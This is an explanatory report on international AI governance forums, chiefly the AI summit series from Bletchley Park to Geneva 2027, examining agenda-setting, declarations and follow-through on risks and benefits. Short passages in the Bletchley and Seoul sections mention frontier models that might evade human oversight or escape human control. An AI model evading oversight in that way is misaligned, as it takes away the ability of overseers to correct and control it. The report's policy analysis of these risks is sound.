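# Can One International Forum Credibly Cover Both AI Risks and AI Benefits?

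## What are these forums, and what would credible coverage of both subjects require?

Switzerland will host the Geneva AI Summit on 21 and 22 June 2027. It is the fifth in a series of international meetings on artificial intelligence (AI) that began at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Each summit has met in a different country, and ministers, company executives, researchers and civil society groups attend. Geneva's two official priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The Swiss communications office, OFCOM, calls the two "complementary" in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). NDTV reported that Albert Rösti, a member of the Swiss government, also argued in a speech in Geneva in July 2026 that responsible innovation and technological progress reinforce each other.

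That may well be true over twenty years, but it is less obvious over two days. Delegations are small, and people who know how to test a model for dangerous abilities rarely know how to get a diagnostic tool into a rural clinic. The Swiss Federal Council has also set itself the demanding aim of creating partnerships and joint approaches with "a lasting impact beyond the summit" (*Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). So the question is whether one forum can do serious work on both the dangers and the benefits of AI, or whether one of them will get only a paragraph in the closing text.

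### What a summit can and cannot oblige anyone to do

A summit is a meeting of heads of government or ministers. It can give officials a deadline, but it has no legal power of its own, so any obligations depend on what the participants sign.

Governments at these forums usually endorse a declaration at the end of the meeting. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the participating states "affirm the necessity and urgency" of addressing a long list of concerns. That sentence sets no tasks or dates for any government, and no court could enforce it. By contrast, a state that ratifies a treaty takes on duties under international law. Declarations are still useful because they establish a common vocabulary and critics can quote them when a government changes course.

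Some closing texts carry even less weight. In November 2026, Barbados and the United Nations (UN) held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, where UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a framework for managing AI risks. *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026) quotes his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, as telling reporters beforehand that "it's not a treaty, it's not regulation", and reports that the organisers planned no negotiated outcome. The hosts issued a "call to action". *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* (Berliner Zeitung) described it as a political appeal without firm funding and noted that nobody yet knew which countries would formally join it.

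A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company or government makes about its own conduct. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen AI developers promised to attack their own models in search of weaknesses, to protect the files that hold a trained model, and to publish plans for handling severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A civil society tracker later judged that six firms had complied fully, four had complied partly, and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. These ratings depend on one group's interpretation of full compliance. No authority could fine the six firms that fell short, because a voluntary commitment carries no legal penalty unless a legislature writes the same promise into law.

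A standing international body continues to exist between meetings. It has a founding text, members and normally a staff and budget, so someone can follow up on late reports. It has only the powers its founding text grants. The UN's scientific panel on AI has forty members with three-year terms, but the UN General Assembly, in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), told it to write summaries that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". A signed founding agreement also doesn't guarantee much by itself. In July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed one in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that speakers at an expert discussion that month thought the organization was more about appearances than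 clear commitments.

The AI summit series itself is not a standing body. It has no charter and no permanent staff, and each host starts largely afresh.

### The main forums

The series shares the field with older institutions that took up AI later and with newer UN forums.

| Forum | Who takes part | Founding purpose | Stated scope on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summit series (2023) | No fixed membership; the host invites governments, companies, researchers and civil society | Safety of the most advanced AI | Wider with each host; for Geneva, prosperity and progress together with trustworthy and safe use |
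| G7 (1975) | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, with the European Union | Economic coordination among large industrial democracies | No fixed remit; in 2026, child safety, supply chains, incident sharing and infrastructure |
| G20 (1999) | 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union | Financial stability after the Asian crisis of the late 1990s | No fixed remit; AI principles of 2019 that draw on the OECD's |
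| OECD (1961) | 38 mostly high-income countries (2025) | Economic cooperation and policy research | Principles for innovative and trustworthy AI; common terms for reporting incidents |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance (2025) | All 193 UN member states, with companies, academia and civil society | International cooperation on AI, in support of the UN's development goals and a narrower digital divide | Opportunities, access, safety and human rights; civilian uses only |
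| AI for Good summit (2017) | Open event that the ITU runs with about 50 UN bodies | Practical uses of AI for public benefit | Health, education, disaster response and food, with sessions on testing and security |

The countries that may attend a forum and those that do can differ considerably. Tanner and colleagues describe the first session of the UN Dialogue, in July 2026, as including all 193 member states, but *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, from the civil society project CADE, reports delegations from 163 countries. The rank of delegates also matters. The United States took part at working level, through a senior adviser. Size is a poor guide to a forum's authority. The ITU's AI for Good summit of 2025 drew more than ten thousand people from around 170 countries, according to ITU's *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (2025),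 but an exhibition cannot commit any of those countries to a policy.

Only the summit series began with danger as its main subject. Before the Paris meeting, Velasco wrote in *The AI Summit Series*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, that no other major forum had focused primarily on advanced AI. That claim needs qualifying since the Bridgetown summit, and the series has moved away from its initial focus on danger. By June 2025, the Swiss Federal Council, in *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025), was describing the meetings as discussions of both opportunities and risks, in society at large and in areas such as medicine, climate and agriculture.

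### Frontier AI, catastrophic risk and the benefits agenda

Frontier AI means general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most capable ones now available. Velasco uses "advanced AI" for the same thing. The term covers Anthropic's Fable 5, a model whose release the US government held up in 2026, but not software that only reads chest X-rays. The boundary shifts with the technology, since a model at the frontier this year may be ordinary in two years. The definition also varies a little between texts. The Bletchley definition, which the forum post *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* quotes in full, also includes specialised systems whose capacity to cause harm rivals that of the leading general models, so it could cover a program that only designs proteins.

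Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction. At Bletchley, governments said frontier systems could cause serious harm through deliberate misuse or through failures of control, in which a system does not do what people intend. A group using a model to design and produce a pandemic virus would be misuse. People disagree about whether current or near-future systems make such an event likely, but a forum can discuss the risk without settling that question.

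The benefits agenda is the part of a forum's programme that deals with gains in medicine, science, and development, and with access to computing power and data. In Bridgetown, for example, participants proposed that neighbouring countries share pools of graphics processing units, the chips that train and run AI models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) presents this as a way to give every country a basic level of computing power. The benefits agenda therefore covers who receives the gains as well as what is invented, and many governments' main worry is that the gains will go to other countries.

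AI also causes many present harms short of catastrophe, such as biased hiring software, lost jobs, invasions of privacy and abusive deepfakes. Speakers often use the word "safety" for both these harms and catastrophic risk. Hung (2025), in *Breaking Down AI Safety*, observes that the term now covers everything from existential risk to inequality and transparency, and warns that without a clear agenda people at the summits confuse one kind of risk with another. The drafters at Bletchley separated the two, listing fairness, bias and privacy among the issues that AI raises in general before turning to "particular safety risks" at the frontier.

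Present harms matter no less than catastrophic risks. Being wrongly refused a job is a real injury, and most people are more likely to experience it than a catastrophe. But the two require different evidence and different people. An auditor can look for bias by comparing past decisions about men and women. There are no past AI catastrophes to study, so the evidence has to come from tests on models and arguments about where the trends lead. An employer or a data protection authority can correct a biased system, but a handful of companies control access to unreleased frontier models. Some cases fit both categories. A cyberattack that closes one hospital is a present harm, and the same technique used against a country's power grid might be a catastrophe.

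Merging catastrophic risk with other safety issues makes it hard to tell what a forum has done. At their 2026 summit in Évian, G7 leaders called for a safer digital space for minors, including age-appropriate chatbots. This is safety work, but it has little bearing on whether anyone could build a weapon with a frontier model. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the UN Dialogue, governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The ranking shows a real difference in priorities, but not how many of those who chose safety had catastrophe in mind.

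### The test of credible coverage

A forum covers a subject credibly when the right people attend, each deliverable has an owner and a due date, follow-up reports are published, and the subject still gets a hearing when it conflicts with the other one. The same test applies to catastrophic risk and to benefits.

A credible forum needs the people who can carry out its decisions and the people who will live with the results. An agreement to test unreleased models needs the firms that hold them. In a policy paper issued at Bletchley, the UK government (2023) listed ten countries, the European Union and ten companies as ready to collaborate on such testing. China was not among them, which limited the arrangement's reach. A plan for shared computing power instead needs finance ministries, lenders, electricity suppliers and the researchers who would use the machines. Capacity at home also affects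 who can contribute, since a government with no team for responding to computer security incidents may have only a diplomat to send. Gill, citing the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, said that high-income countries have 500 such teams and low-income countries have six.

It is easier to hold parties to a commitment that says who is responsible and sets a deadline. The Seoul pledge had sixteen named signatories and a deadline, so an outside group could count the failures. The Bridgetown proposals are looser. Guterres asked member states to develop his framework within a year, which sets a deadline but makes no particular government responsible. He has also proposed a global fund for AI capacity-building, with a target of about three billion dollars in initial pledges, and according to Berliner Zeitung the closing text names no donors. Donors may still come forward, but until they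 do, a health ministry cannot plan around the money.

A travelling summit is weakest at reporting, since each host has its own themes to promote and little reason to audit its predecessor's. Civil society did the checking for Seoul. Follow-up is also weak in the G7, whose Hiroshima AI Process includes a framework for reporting on AI practices. Members updated the framework in May 2026, but the leaders' texts in June did not mention the process. Switzerland's OFCOM has said that it wants to help establish continuity for the outcomes of the summit series, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship*. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, as Swissinfo reported in *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026), so somebody will need to raise any promises made in Geneva again there.

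A hearing in cases of conflict is the least familiar part of the test and the easiest to leave out. Safety and benefit often support each other, because a hospital will not adopt a tool it cannot trust, but they can also conflict. When the US government held up Fable 5, Tanner and colleagues report, countries in an American-led supply-chain partnership wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to US frontier models. Restricting a powerful model, whether or not the restriction is justified, also limits who may use it. Open release widens access, since researchers in poorer countries can download and adapt the models, but the developer cannot recall them if they turn out to be dangerous. The UN Dialogue's terms of reference list both safe, secure AI and open AI models as topics, but give no rule for choosing between them when they conflict. A forum gives each subject a hearing if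 people who speak for it can object before the text is final and receive an answer on the record. Organisers who assume that the two priorities are complementary have little reason to set aside time for these objections.

The test measures how seriously a forum treats a subject, not whether its policies work. A meeting could satisfy all four parts and still back a useless project. The test is also hard for a two-day event to meet, and Hung makes a fair case that broad conversations help people agree on priorities before anyone can draft a task. A summit can meet the standard with help, for instance by handing a task to a body that will still exist the next year.

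Mentioning a benefit of AI in a declaration can achieve very little. Suppose that forty governments end a summit with a declaration containing this sentence: "We recognise the potential of AI to speed the discovery of new antibiotics and resolve to work together to realise it." Newspapers report that the summit covered medicine. But the delegations came from digital and foreign ministries, and nobody in the room had ever developed a drug or run a clinical trial. The sentence assigns no work and sets no deadline. The next host prefers to talk about farming, and nobody follows up on the antibiotics. At the same summit, delegates in a session on catastrophic risk agree to urge tight limits on models with advanced skill in biology, without asking whether antibiotic researchers would lose a tool they depend on.

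A better version need not be much longer. It could name a research agency that will open a shared library of test data by a given month, and require the agency to report to the next summit on how many laboratories have used the library. Drug researchers would help draft the text. They would also attend the session about limits and have time there to say which uses they need to keep.

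## Who decides what goes on the agenda?

In the AI summit series, the host government nearly always sets the agenda. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025), a policy memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, calls this a host-led agenda, meaning that the host consults technical experts and other interested groups but makes the final decision on topics and deliverables. The host's control isn't complete, because an agenda takes shape over a year or more and other people have several chances in that time to get a subject added or removed.

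### Choosing the host

The series has no agreed procedure for choosing a host. Velasco and colleagues call the process ad hoc and point out that hosts differ in their resources and networks. They recommend neutral venues, because a summit on AI governance achieves little if the major AI powers stay away.

The choice of Geneva shows how this works in practice. In January 2026, the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026) confirmed that Switzerland wanted to host. The government had prepared its offer in close collaboration with India, the host at the time, and left the final decision to the New Delhi summit in February. Swiss President Guy Parmelin announced the result there and promised to work with the United Arab Emirates, the host after Switzerland, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

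Nobody formally adds or removes a subject when the host is chosen, but the choice affects everything that follows because each government brings its own priorities. It also favours countries that can pay. A government without the money or staff to run a summit has to get its subjects onto another host's agenda.

### The host's stated goals

The host then announces the meeting's objectives. Before Bletchley, the UK government published five. Four concerned safety: a shared understanding of the risks from frontier AI, a process for international collaboration, measures that individual organisations should take, and joint research. The fifth was to show how safe development would let people use AI for good around the world. Benefits were on the agenda from the start, but as a reason for the safety work.

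Just before the summit, trade unions and campaign groups wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, to complain that this narrow focus neglected people AI was already harming, such as workers dismissed by an algorithm. They could embarrass the government but had no power to change its objectives.

France chose a much wider programme for Paris in 2025. Velasco and colleagues, writing shortly beforehand, report that it had tracks on subjects such as the future of work, and innovation and culture, and that the organisers expected more than 90 countries. They thought such a programme might include more people, but doubted that every subject needed coordination at a summit. The decision was France's, and earlier hosts had no power to keep the series on its original subject.

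India widened the programme again. A week before the New Delhi summit, Abhishek Singh, the head of the government's India AI Mission and one of the lead organisers, described three goals in Transformer's *India’s AI summit is trying to do too much*. The first was for countries to discuss how AI could empower people and promote innovation. The second was to present India as a provider of AI services to the whole world. The third was to widen access to computing power, datasets and algorithms, particularly for the global south. The second goal is export promotion, and it is hard to imagine an international committee choosing it.

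None of the three goals concerned catastrophic risk. Singh told Transformer that the safety and security of frontier models remained "on the table", but also that conversations had "moved on from Bletchley Park" and that over two years "the worst has not come true". That is a fair reply to anyone who had predicted a catastrophe by 2026, but a weaker reason to give the subject less time, because models could do far more in 2026 than in 2023. Transformer noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had warned the week before that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest models.

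### Working groups, chairs and consultations

India set up seven working groups, which the organisers called "chakras", on topics including human capital; economic development and social good; and resilience, innovation and efficiency. One group, Safe and Trusted AI, covered safety, with Brazil and Japan as co-chairs.

According to Transformer, this group planned to deliver a "trusted AI commons", which is a collection of tools for tasks such as evaluating AI systems and reducing bias, and a global governance framework for AI. Few details of the framework were available a week before the summit. Engineers can assemble a library of tools without settling any political dispute, but a governance framework requires governments to agree on who would govern whom, and a week is very little time for that.

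The chairs of a working group usually have much influence over its content, since they run the meetings and often write the first draft. Brazil and Japan, for example, could press for a particular kind of safety tool or for more attention to bias than to weapons. But they could not make their group, one of seven, the main business of the summit, because the host had settled that when it drew up the list of groups.

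People from outside government can propose subjects through consultations, but they can't insist on them. In spring 2026, the ICT4Peace Foundation held a workshop in Zürich at the Swiss government's invitation. About 40 people from government, business, academia and civil society discussed what the 2027 Geneva summit might achieve, and two Swiss ambassadors moderated, according to Digital Watch's *ICT4Peace hosts workshop to support preparations for Geneva 2027 AI Summit* (2026). The resulting report, ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026), records clear frustration with summits that produce principles but no implementation. It also mentions a concern that Switzerland lacks investors willing to bring its inventions to market.

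Forty people can't speak for everyone with a stake in AI, and participants in a workshop at a Zürich technology conference will talk more about investors than participants in Nairobi would. According to OFCOM, the government has since opened wider consultations to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society through Road to Geneva, a programme of events before the summit. Open consultations still favour organisations with staff to spare, and the host has no duty to explain why it has ignored a proposal.

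Groups that fail to get a subject onto the official programme can organise their own work alongside it. In New Delhi, Rachel Adams of the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa and several partner organisations planned to launch a research network on AI safety in the global south. She told Transformer that mainstream safety discussions had included too little expertise from those countries. A network like this can continue when the host changes, which is not guaranteed for most items on the official programme.

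### Invitations

The host also draws up the guest list. The UK invited 28 participants to the first day of Bletchley, including China, Kenya and the European Union, but only a subset of them to a leaders' session on the second day. That smaller group agreed an additional statement on safety testing. The Seoul summit used the same list and format. A country could therefore attend the summit and sign its declaration without taking part in the discussion that dealt most directly with frontier models.

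Velasco and colleagues distinguish attendance from "level of involvement", which is how far a country can shape the agenda, join the negotiations and influence the final documents. The distinction matters more as more countries attend. Ninety delegations bring more concerns than 28, but they can't all negotiate a text together quickly, so a smaller group is likely to do the drafting, and the host has a large say in who belongs to it.

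The rank of the guests matters too. Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen* reports that Switzerland plans to invite mainly the ministers responsible for AI to Geneva, instead of heads of state or government. These ministers should know the subject better than a president does, but they usually can't commit the defence budget or tell the health ministry to share its data. Velasco and colleagues credit the involvement of heads of state with getting companies to give AI safety a higher priority, and the Geneva summit will be able to put less of that pressure on them.

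### The final text

Officials negotiate most of a declaration before the ministers arrive. The leading negotiators, known as sherpas, are the personal representatives of heads of state or government. The host normally circulates a draft, and the others propose changes.

At this point, any government whose signature the host badly wants has some power over the wording. A large developing country may ask for a sentence on access to computing power, and a country with big AI companies may want a sentence on regulation softened. But a summit declaration doesn't need unanimous support. In Paris, the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign and the others went ahead. A government therefore can't veto a subject if the host is prepared to lose its signature.

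In New Delhi, the organisers delayed the declaration by a day to gain more signatories. The delay could be innocent, since a delegation may need permission from its capital to sign. But a host that measures success by the number of signatures also has a reason to drop whatever the last few governments dislike. Late additions tend to be harmless, because nobody has time to negotiate a new task with a budget and someone responsible for it.

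### Switzerland's choices for Geneva

The Swiss government had national reasons for hosting well before it announced any priorities. In a planning paper, BAKOM (2026), as OFCOM is known in German, argued that a summit would strengthen Geneva at a time when international organisations, many of them based there, were in crisis. It would also draw attention to Switzerland's contribution to AI innovation and to "AI sovereignty", roughly a country's ability to build and run its own systems. The paper's example was a language model that Swiss universities were training.

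The stated aims then shifted a little. In November 2025, Switzerland Global Enterprise's *Switzerland plans AI summit in Geneva in 2027* (2025) reported that the country wanted to present itself as a research and innovation hub, and that one focus would be human and fundamental rights. On 12 August 2026, the Swiss Federal Council chose the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and two priorities, prosperity and trustworthy use. Human rights were no longer a separate priority. They could easily come under trust, and Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, had told a UN meeting in July that AI must be firmly anchored in them, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). But people who want a session on human rights now have to argue that it fits one of the two priorities.

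On the same day, the government appointed Fabiola Gianotti as its delegate for the summit. She is a former director-general of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. She has overall charge of coordination and will help to shape the summit's practical focus, recruit senior participants and suggest initiatives. Rösti's department leads the preparatory work, together with the foreign and economic affairs departments. Gianotti is therefore probably the first person to approach about adding a subject to the programme, although she has to work within the two priorities. OFCOM describes these as "sufficiently open" to take in new developments. They are broad enough that almost any subject would fit, and a subject could also be dropped without changing them.

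At an industry forum in Bern in September, Rösti said the summit's most important goal was to show that Switzerland offers the best basis for investing in AI projects, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). He was speaking to a business audience, and he also said that no country could answer the open questions about AI regulation alone. But the investment goal is consistent with the earlier planning paper, and like India, which wanted to sell AI services, Switzerland saw the summit partly as a way to attract business.

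In October, a group of members from all six parliamentary groups in the National Council, the lower house, pushed back and called for extreme risks to be at the centre of the summit. They wanted more resources and verifiable results instead of non-binding declarations of intent, according to Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA*. Schurter (2026), in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*, presented the demand as political pressure on a minister who favours weak regulation.

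The Swiss government responded in November, and its answers depended on what each motion asked for. A motion must pass both chambers of parliament before it obliges the government to act. cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an* reports that the government was ready to accept the cross-party motions. These would require it to work actively in Geneva towards internationally coordinated minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models, and to support a network for shared safety standards, with independent evaluation and verification. The government gave no reasons for agreeing, and the National Council had yet to vote.

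The Swiss government rejected a separate motion from Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 co-signatories. They wanted Switzerland to use the summit to start an international process towards a legally binding agreement on severe AI risks. According to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026), the government shared part of their concern. The two answers suggest that it will sponsor work on standards but does not want a treaty process to start in Geneva. That would fit Rösti's stated preference for minimal regulation.

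Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of parliament and one of the sponsors of the cross-party demand, thinks the campaign worked. In a November column, Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt*, he wrote that the government had become keener after some initial hesitation and now spoke more ambitiously about the summit in public. He has an interest in saying so, but the order of events supports him. The August priorities had referred only to trustworthy, responsible and safe use, and three months later the government was willing to pursue standards specifically for extreme risks. When the host sets the agenda, its own parliament can apparently influence it, which foreign governments and campaigners find very difficult.

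### Companies and sponsors

The government currently estimates that the main event in Geneva will cost about CHF 6 million, and sponsors may pay part of it. The Federal Council has ruled that their contributions will not influence the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports the same rule. The rule is sensible, and outsiders could check whether it was followed if the government published who had paid, how much, and which topics each sponsor had proposed.

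Business can also influence a summit in ways other than money. The industry association digitalswitzerland coordinates a national AI Action Plan with public, scientific and business bodies. Rösti encouraged the project, and the association expects the plan to be the central Swiss contribution to the summit. In *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027*, it also calls itself an official partner and says it is planning a large side event. In his speech in Bern, Rösti said that Swiss business and research would be mainly responsible for the innovation half of the motto. The government has therefore given companies a large part in the benefits agenda, and a rule on sponsorship wouldn't change that.

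This arrangement helps because firms and laboratories know which projects are ready, and officials often don't. But if businesses help to write the programme on benefits, it will probably favour products with paying customers. It could miss new antibiotics, for example, since doctors try to use them sparingly and they earn little. A health ministry or a charity would have to make the case for them.

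AI developers have a stronger kind of influence, because some agenda items depend on their cooperation. Singh wanted frontier companies to promise in New Delhi to share data on how people use their models, similar to what Anthropic already publishes, so that governments could plan training for workers whose jobs were changing. The host had put the subject on the agenda, but any developer could make the item meaningless by refusing, and a week before the summit Singh called the companies' agreement a "work in progress".

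Companies also take part in the debate about how the series should work. Two Google DeepMind employees co-wrote the Oxford memo, as did Henry de Zoete, who led the British government's work on Bletchley. The memo argues that the series should keep its core focus on advanced AI and that leading companies should have a place in the core group, at least as observers. It also states that not every author agrees with every recommendation. Some of the people recommending a return to the first summit's focus helped design that summit or work for a company it concerned, though this doesn't make their arguments wrong.

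### Four ways to set an agenda

Velasco and colleagues compare the present system with three alternatives.

| Option | Who chooses the subjects | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host-led | The host government | Clear ownership, and freedom to respond to new problems | Topics change with each host, and unfinished work may lapse |
| Parallel workstreams | Separate groups, such as business or civil society, which report to the main meeting | Specialists can continue when the main meeting turns to something else | High cost, and groups that work in isolation |
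| Coordinated succession | Three successive hosts, which agree a shared plan | Continuity and predictability, with some freedom for each host | The three must agree, and the largest may dominate |
| Steering committee | A standing international group | Long memory and expert advice | Slow consensus, and disputes over who gets a seat |

The memo recommends coordinated succession. The idea comes from the European Union, where three countries with consecutive turns in the rotating presidency draw up a joint 18-month programme. Each AI summit host would still choose its own priorities and have the final say over its deliverables, but within a common plan. Companies and researchers would know the coming subjects a year or two ahead and could prepare.

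Suppose that India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates had agreed on such a plan in 2025, and that it included shared methods for testing frontier models. India could still have given most of its time in New Delhi to computing power and datasets, but it would have had to hand the testing work over to Switzerland in some usable state, and the Swiss would have had a reason to ask about it. The same would apply to a shared library of data for drug research.

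Summit hosts have informally begun something like this, since Switzerland prepared its offer with India and has promised to collaborate with the Emirates. This cooperation is still far from a joint plan, because two governments can exchange advice about security and hotels without agreeing on any agenda topic. Timing is also a difficulty. Three six-month European presidencies take 18 months, but the summits in New Delhi, Geneva and the Emirates will span two years or more, and the technology may change so much in that time that the plan no longer makes sense. The memo therefore asks for regular reviews.

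A steering committee could draw on more countries, but its members need real influence. Velasco and colleagues cite the Global Partnership on AI, which France and Canada launched and the OECD now hosts, as having used this approach. They warn that the approach is ineffective if the members from outside government are there only for show.

Under the memo's detailed proposal, a committee of leading AI countries would keep a multi-year plan and set the agenda on advanced AI, while each host would choose the programme on public benefits. This would give work on risks much more continuity than work on benefits. A host that cared about farming could still drop its predecessor's work on medicine. Medical research takes longer than the gap between two summits, so the benefits agenda needs a multi-year plan at least as much as the safety agenda does.

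### A mandate that all member states negotiate

By contrast, governments agreed to create the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, then negotiated its terms of reference in the General Assembly. Costa Rica and Spain led the talks, and the Assembly adopted the text without a vote in August 2025. Every member state could propose a subject or object to one, and no host could later remove safety or access from the list because it preferred other subjects.

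Setting an agenda by consensus takes time. Nearly two years passed between the compact and the first session in July 2026, whereas the Swiss government fixed its two priorities at a single meeting. Consensus tends to produce a long agenda, since the easiest way to settle an argument over two subjects is to include both. It can also keep a subject off the agenda altogether, as it did with military AI, no matter how many countries want to discuss it.

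Equal rights on paper also don't give every country equal influence. A large mission in New York can send a specialist to each round of drafting, while a small one may have a single diplomat for all of technology. Coalitions partly make up for this. At the July session, Rösti spoke for about forty countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, which Switzerland chairs this year, and named arbitrary surveillance and disinformation among the threats that governments should recognise. He also said that Switzerland would use its own summit in Geneva in 2027 to press for developing countries' participation in AI. As host, Switzerland will have more influence over the agenda there than it had at the UN, where it needed a coalition to give its priorities weight.

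## What did the four AI summits deliver on risks and on benefits?

In the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, governments warned that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. The New Delhi declaration, issued a little over two years later, does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". The later hosts wanted to talk about what AI could do for people, but neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration mentions medicine or health. The Bletchley Declaration does name health as one of the public services that AI could improve.

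Much of the practical work came from company promises, a report by scientists and a new foundation, all separate from the summit declarations. The older of these have had more than two years to produce results.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The Bletchley Declaration has a short passage on danger. Its signatories saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, in the most significant capabilities of frontier models. They worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and thought that frontier systems might also amplify risks such as disinformation. Part of their reasoning was that nobody fully understands what these models can do, so the dangers are hard to predict.

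The declaration opens with the opportunities AI offers. The signatories hoped for gains in health, education, food security, science, clean energy, biodiversity and climate. They also welcomed policies that would help developing countries build their own AI capacity. But they assigned no one any work in these fields and promised no money. They mentioned biotechnology only as a danger, although a model skilled in biology may also help develop medicines.

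The signatories went somewhat further on risks, agreeing to build a shared scientific understanding of the dangers and keep it current as models improved. Each government would also develop its own policies, which might include safety testing tools, ways to measure what a model can do, and more openness from companies. The governments accepted that their approaches might differ, so a country with no law on frontier AI could endorse the text and still have none a year later. They also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier safety. The only date in the document was for the next meeting, in 2024.

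Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the declaration, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) calls it a landmark agreement. The UK hosted the summit and had reason to praise the result, but the list of countries supports the claim. China and the United States both endorsed a text on catastrophic harm from AI, and so did India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia.

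The more concrete results came from outside the declaration. The UK government told Parliament in writing that it had set up the world's first AI Safety Institute to test models and do research. It also reported that it had encouraged leading companies to publish their safety policies before the summit and commissioned a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI.

Testing started slowly. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that governments and companies recognised the importance of working together on it, but this was a chair's statement, which is the host's own account of a discussion and carries no signatures. Six months later, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), Politico had found that three of four major developers had not yet given the new institute the access to unreleased models that they had agreed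 to at Bletchley. The delay may have had technical or legal causes, but either way the institute had no power to require access.

The scientific report has lasted better. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern machine learning, led a review of what researchers knew about the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. His team published an interim version just before the Seoul summit in May 2024. States in Seoul resolved to support further editions, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The first full *International AI Safety Report* followed in January 2025, in time for the Paris summit, and the second came out in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. Every host since Bletchley has therefore had a recent summary of the evidence on risks.

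The 2026 edition covers what general-purpose AI can do now and might do by 2030, what dangers follow, and how developers and governments can manage them. The types of misuse it covers are fraud and other crime with AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. The malfunctions it covers range from ordinary mistakes to systems that might escape human control. It also considers the effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions. The report includes both present harms and catastrophic risks, and makes clear which is which. The chapters on management discuss testing, technical safeguards, models that anyone can download, and ways for society to withstand an attack that gets through. The report leaves the choice of policy to governments.

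By the test of credible coverage, this report is among the best things the summit series has produced. It has a named chair, and each edition has come out in time for a summit. Scientists wrote it for ministers, who don't have to act on it or even read it. The report has no counterpart on benefits. Governments at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi never commissioned a comparable review of which uses of AI in medicine and science work, for whom and at what cost. A minister can look up how strong the evidence is on AI-assisted cyberattacks in the report, but has to look outside the summit series for the same information on AI-assisted diagnosis.

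### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the second summit. Leaders agreed a declaration and an annex on the first day, and ministers agreed a longer statement on the second. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by Australia's Department of Industry, reproduces all three documents.

The leaders came from ten countries and the European Union, the same parties that had discussed safety testing at Bletchley. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU supported the second day's statement. China endorsed neither the leaders' text nor the ministers' statement. Six months after Bletchley, the summits had not produced another document on severe risks that both China and the United States endorsed.

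Leaders at the Seoul summit presented safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals, and observers disagree about whether it was still a safety summit. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* called it the second event on AI safety. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the move away from an exclusive focus on safety to Paris, which implies that Seoul still had that focus. *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, from the law firm Freshfields, set out all three priorities and then called the coming French meeting the next AI safety summit. The British government's closing announcement gave the three themes equal prominence.

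The disagreement mostly disappears if one separates the themes from the promises. The programme included innovation and inclusivity, and the ministers named healthcare, administration, welfare and education as public services that could benefit from AI. But the two promises with a deadline, one from governments and one from companies, both concerned severe risks.

The governments' promise concerned thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk unless somebody added protections. Freshfields gives examples from the ministers' statement: a model might help malicious people acquire chemical or biological weapons, or it might be able to evade human oversight. The ministers aimed to develop proposals for shared thresholds before the Paris summit, nine months later. Shared thresholds would be useful because firms now choose their own. A company that sets its threshold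 high can release a model that a more cautious competitor would withhold, and the competitor loses customers.

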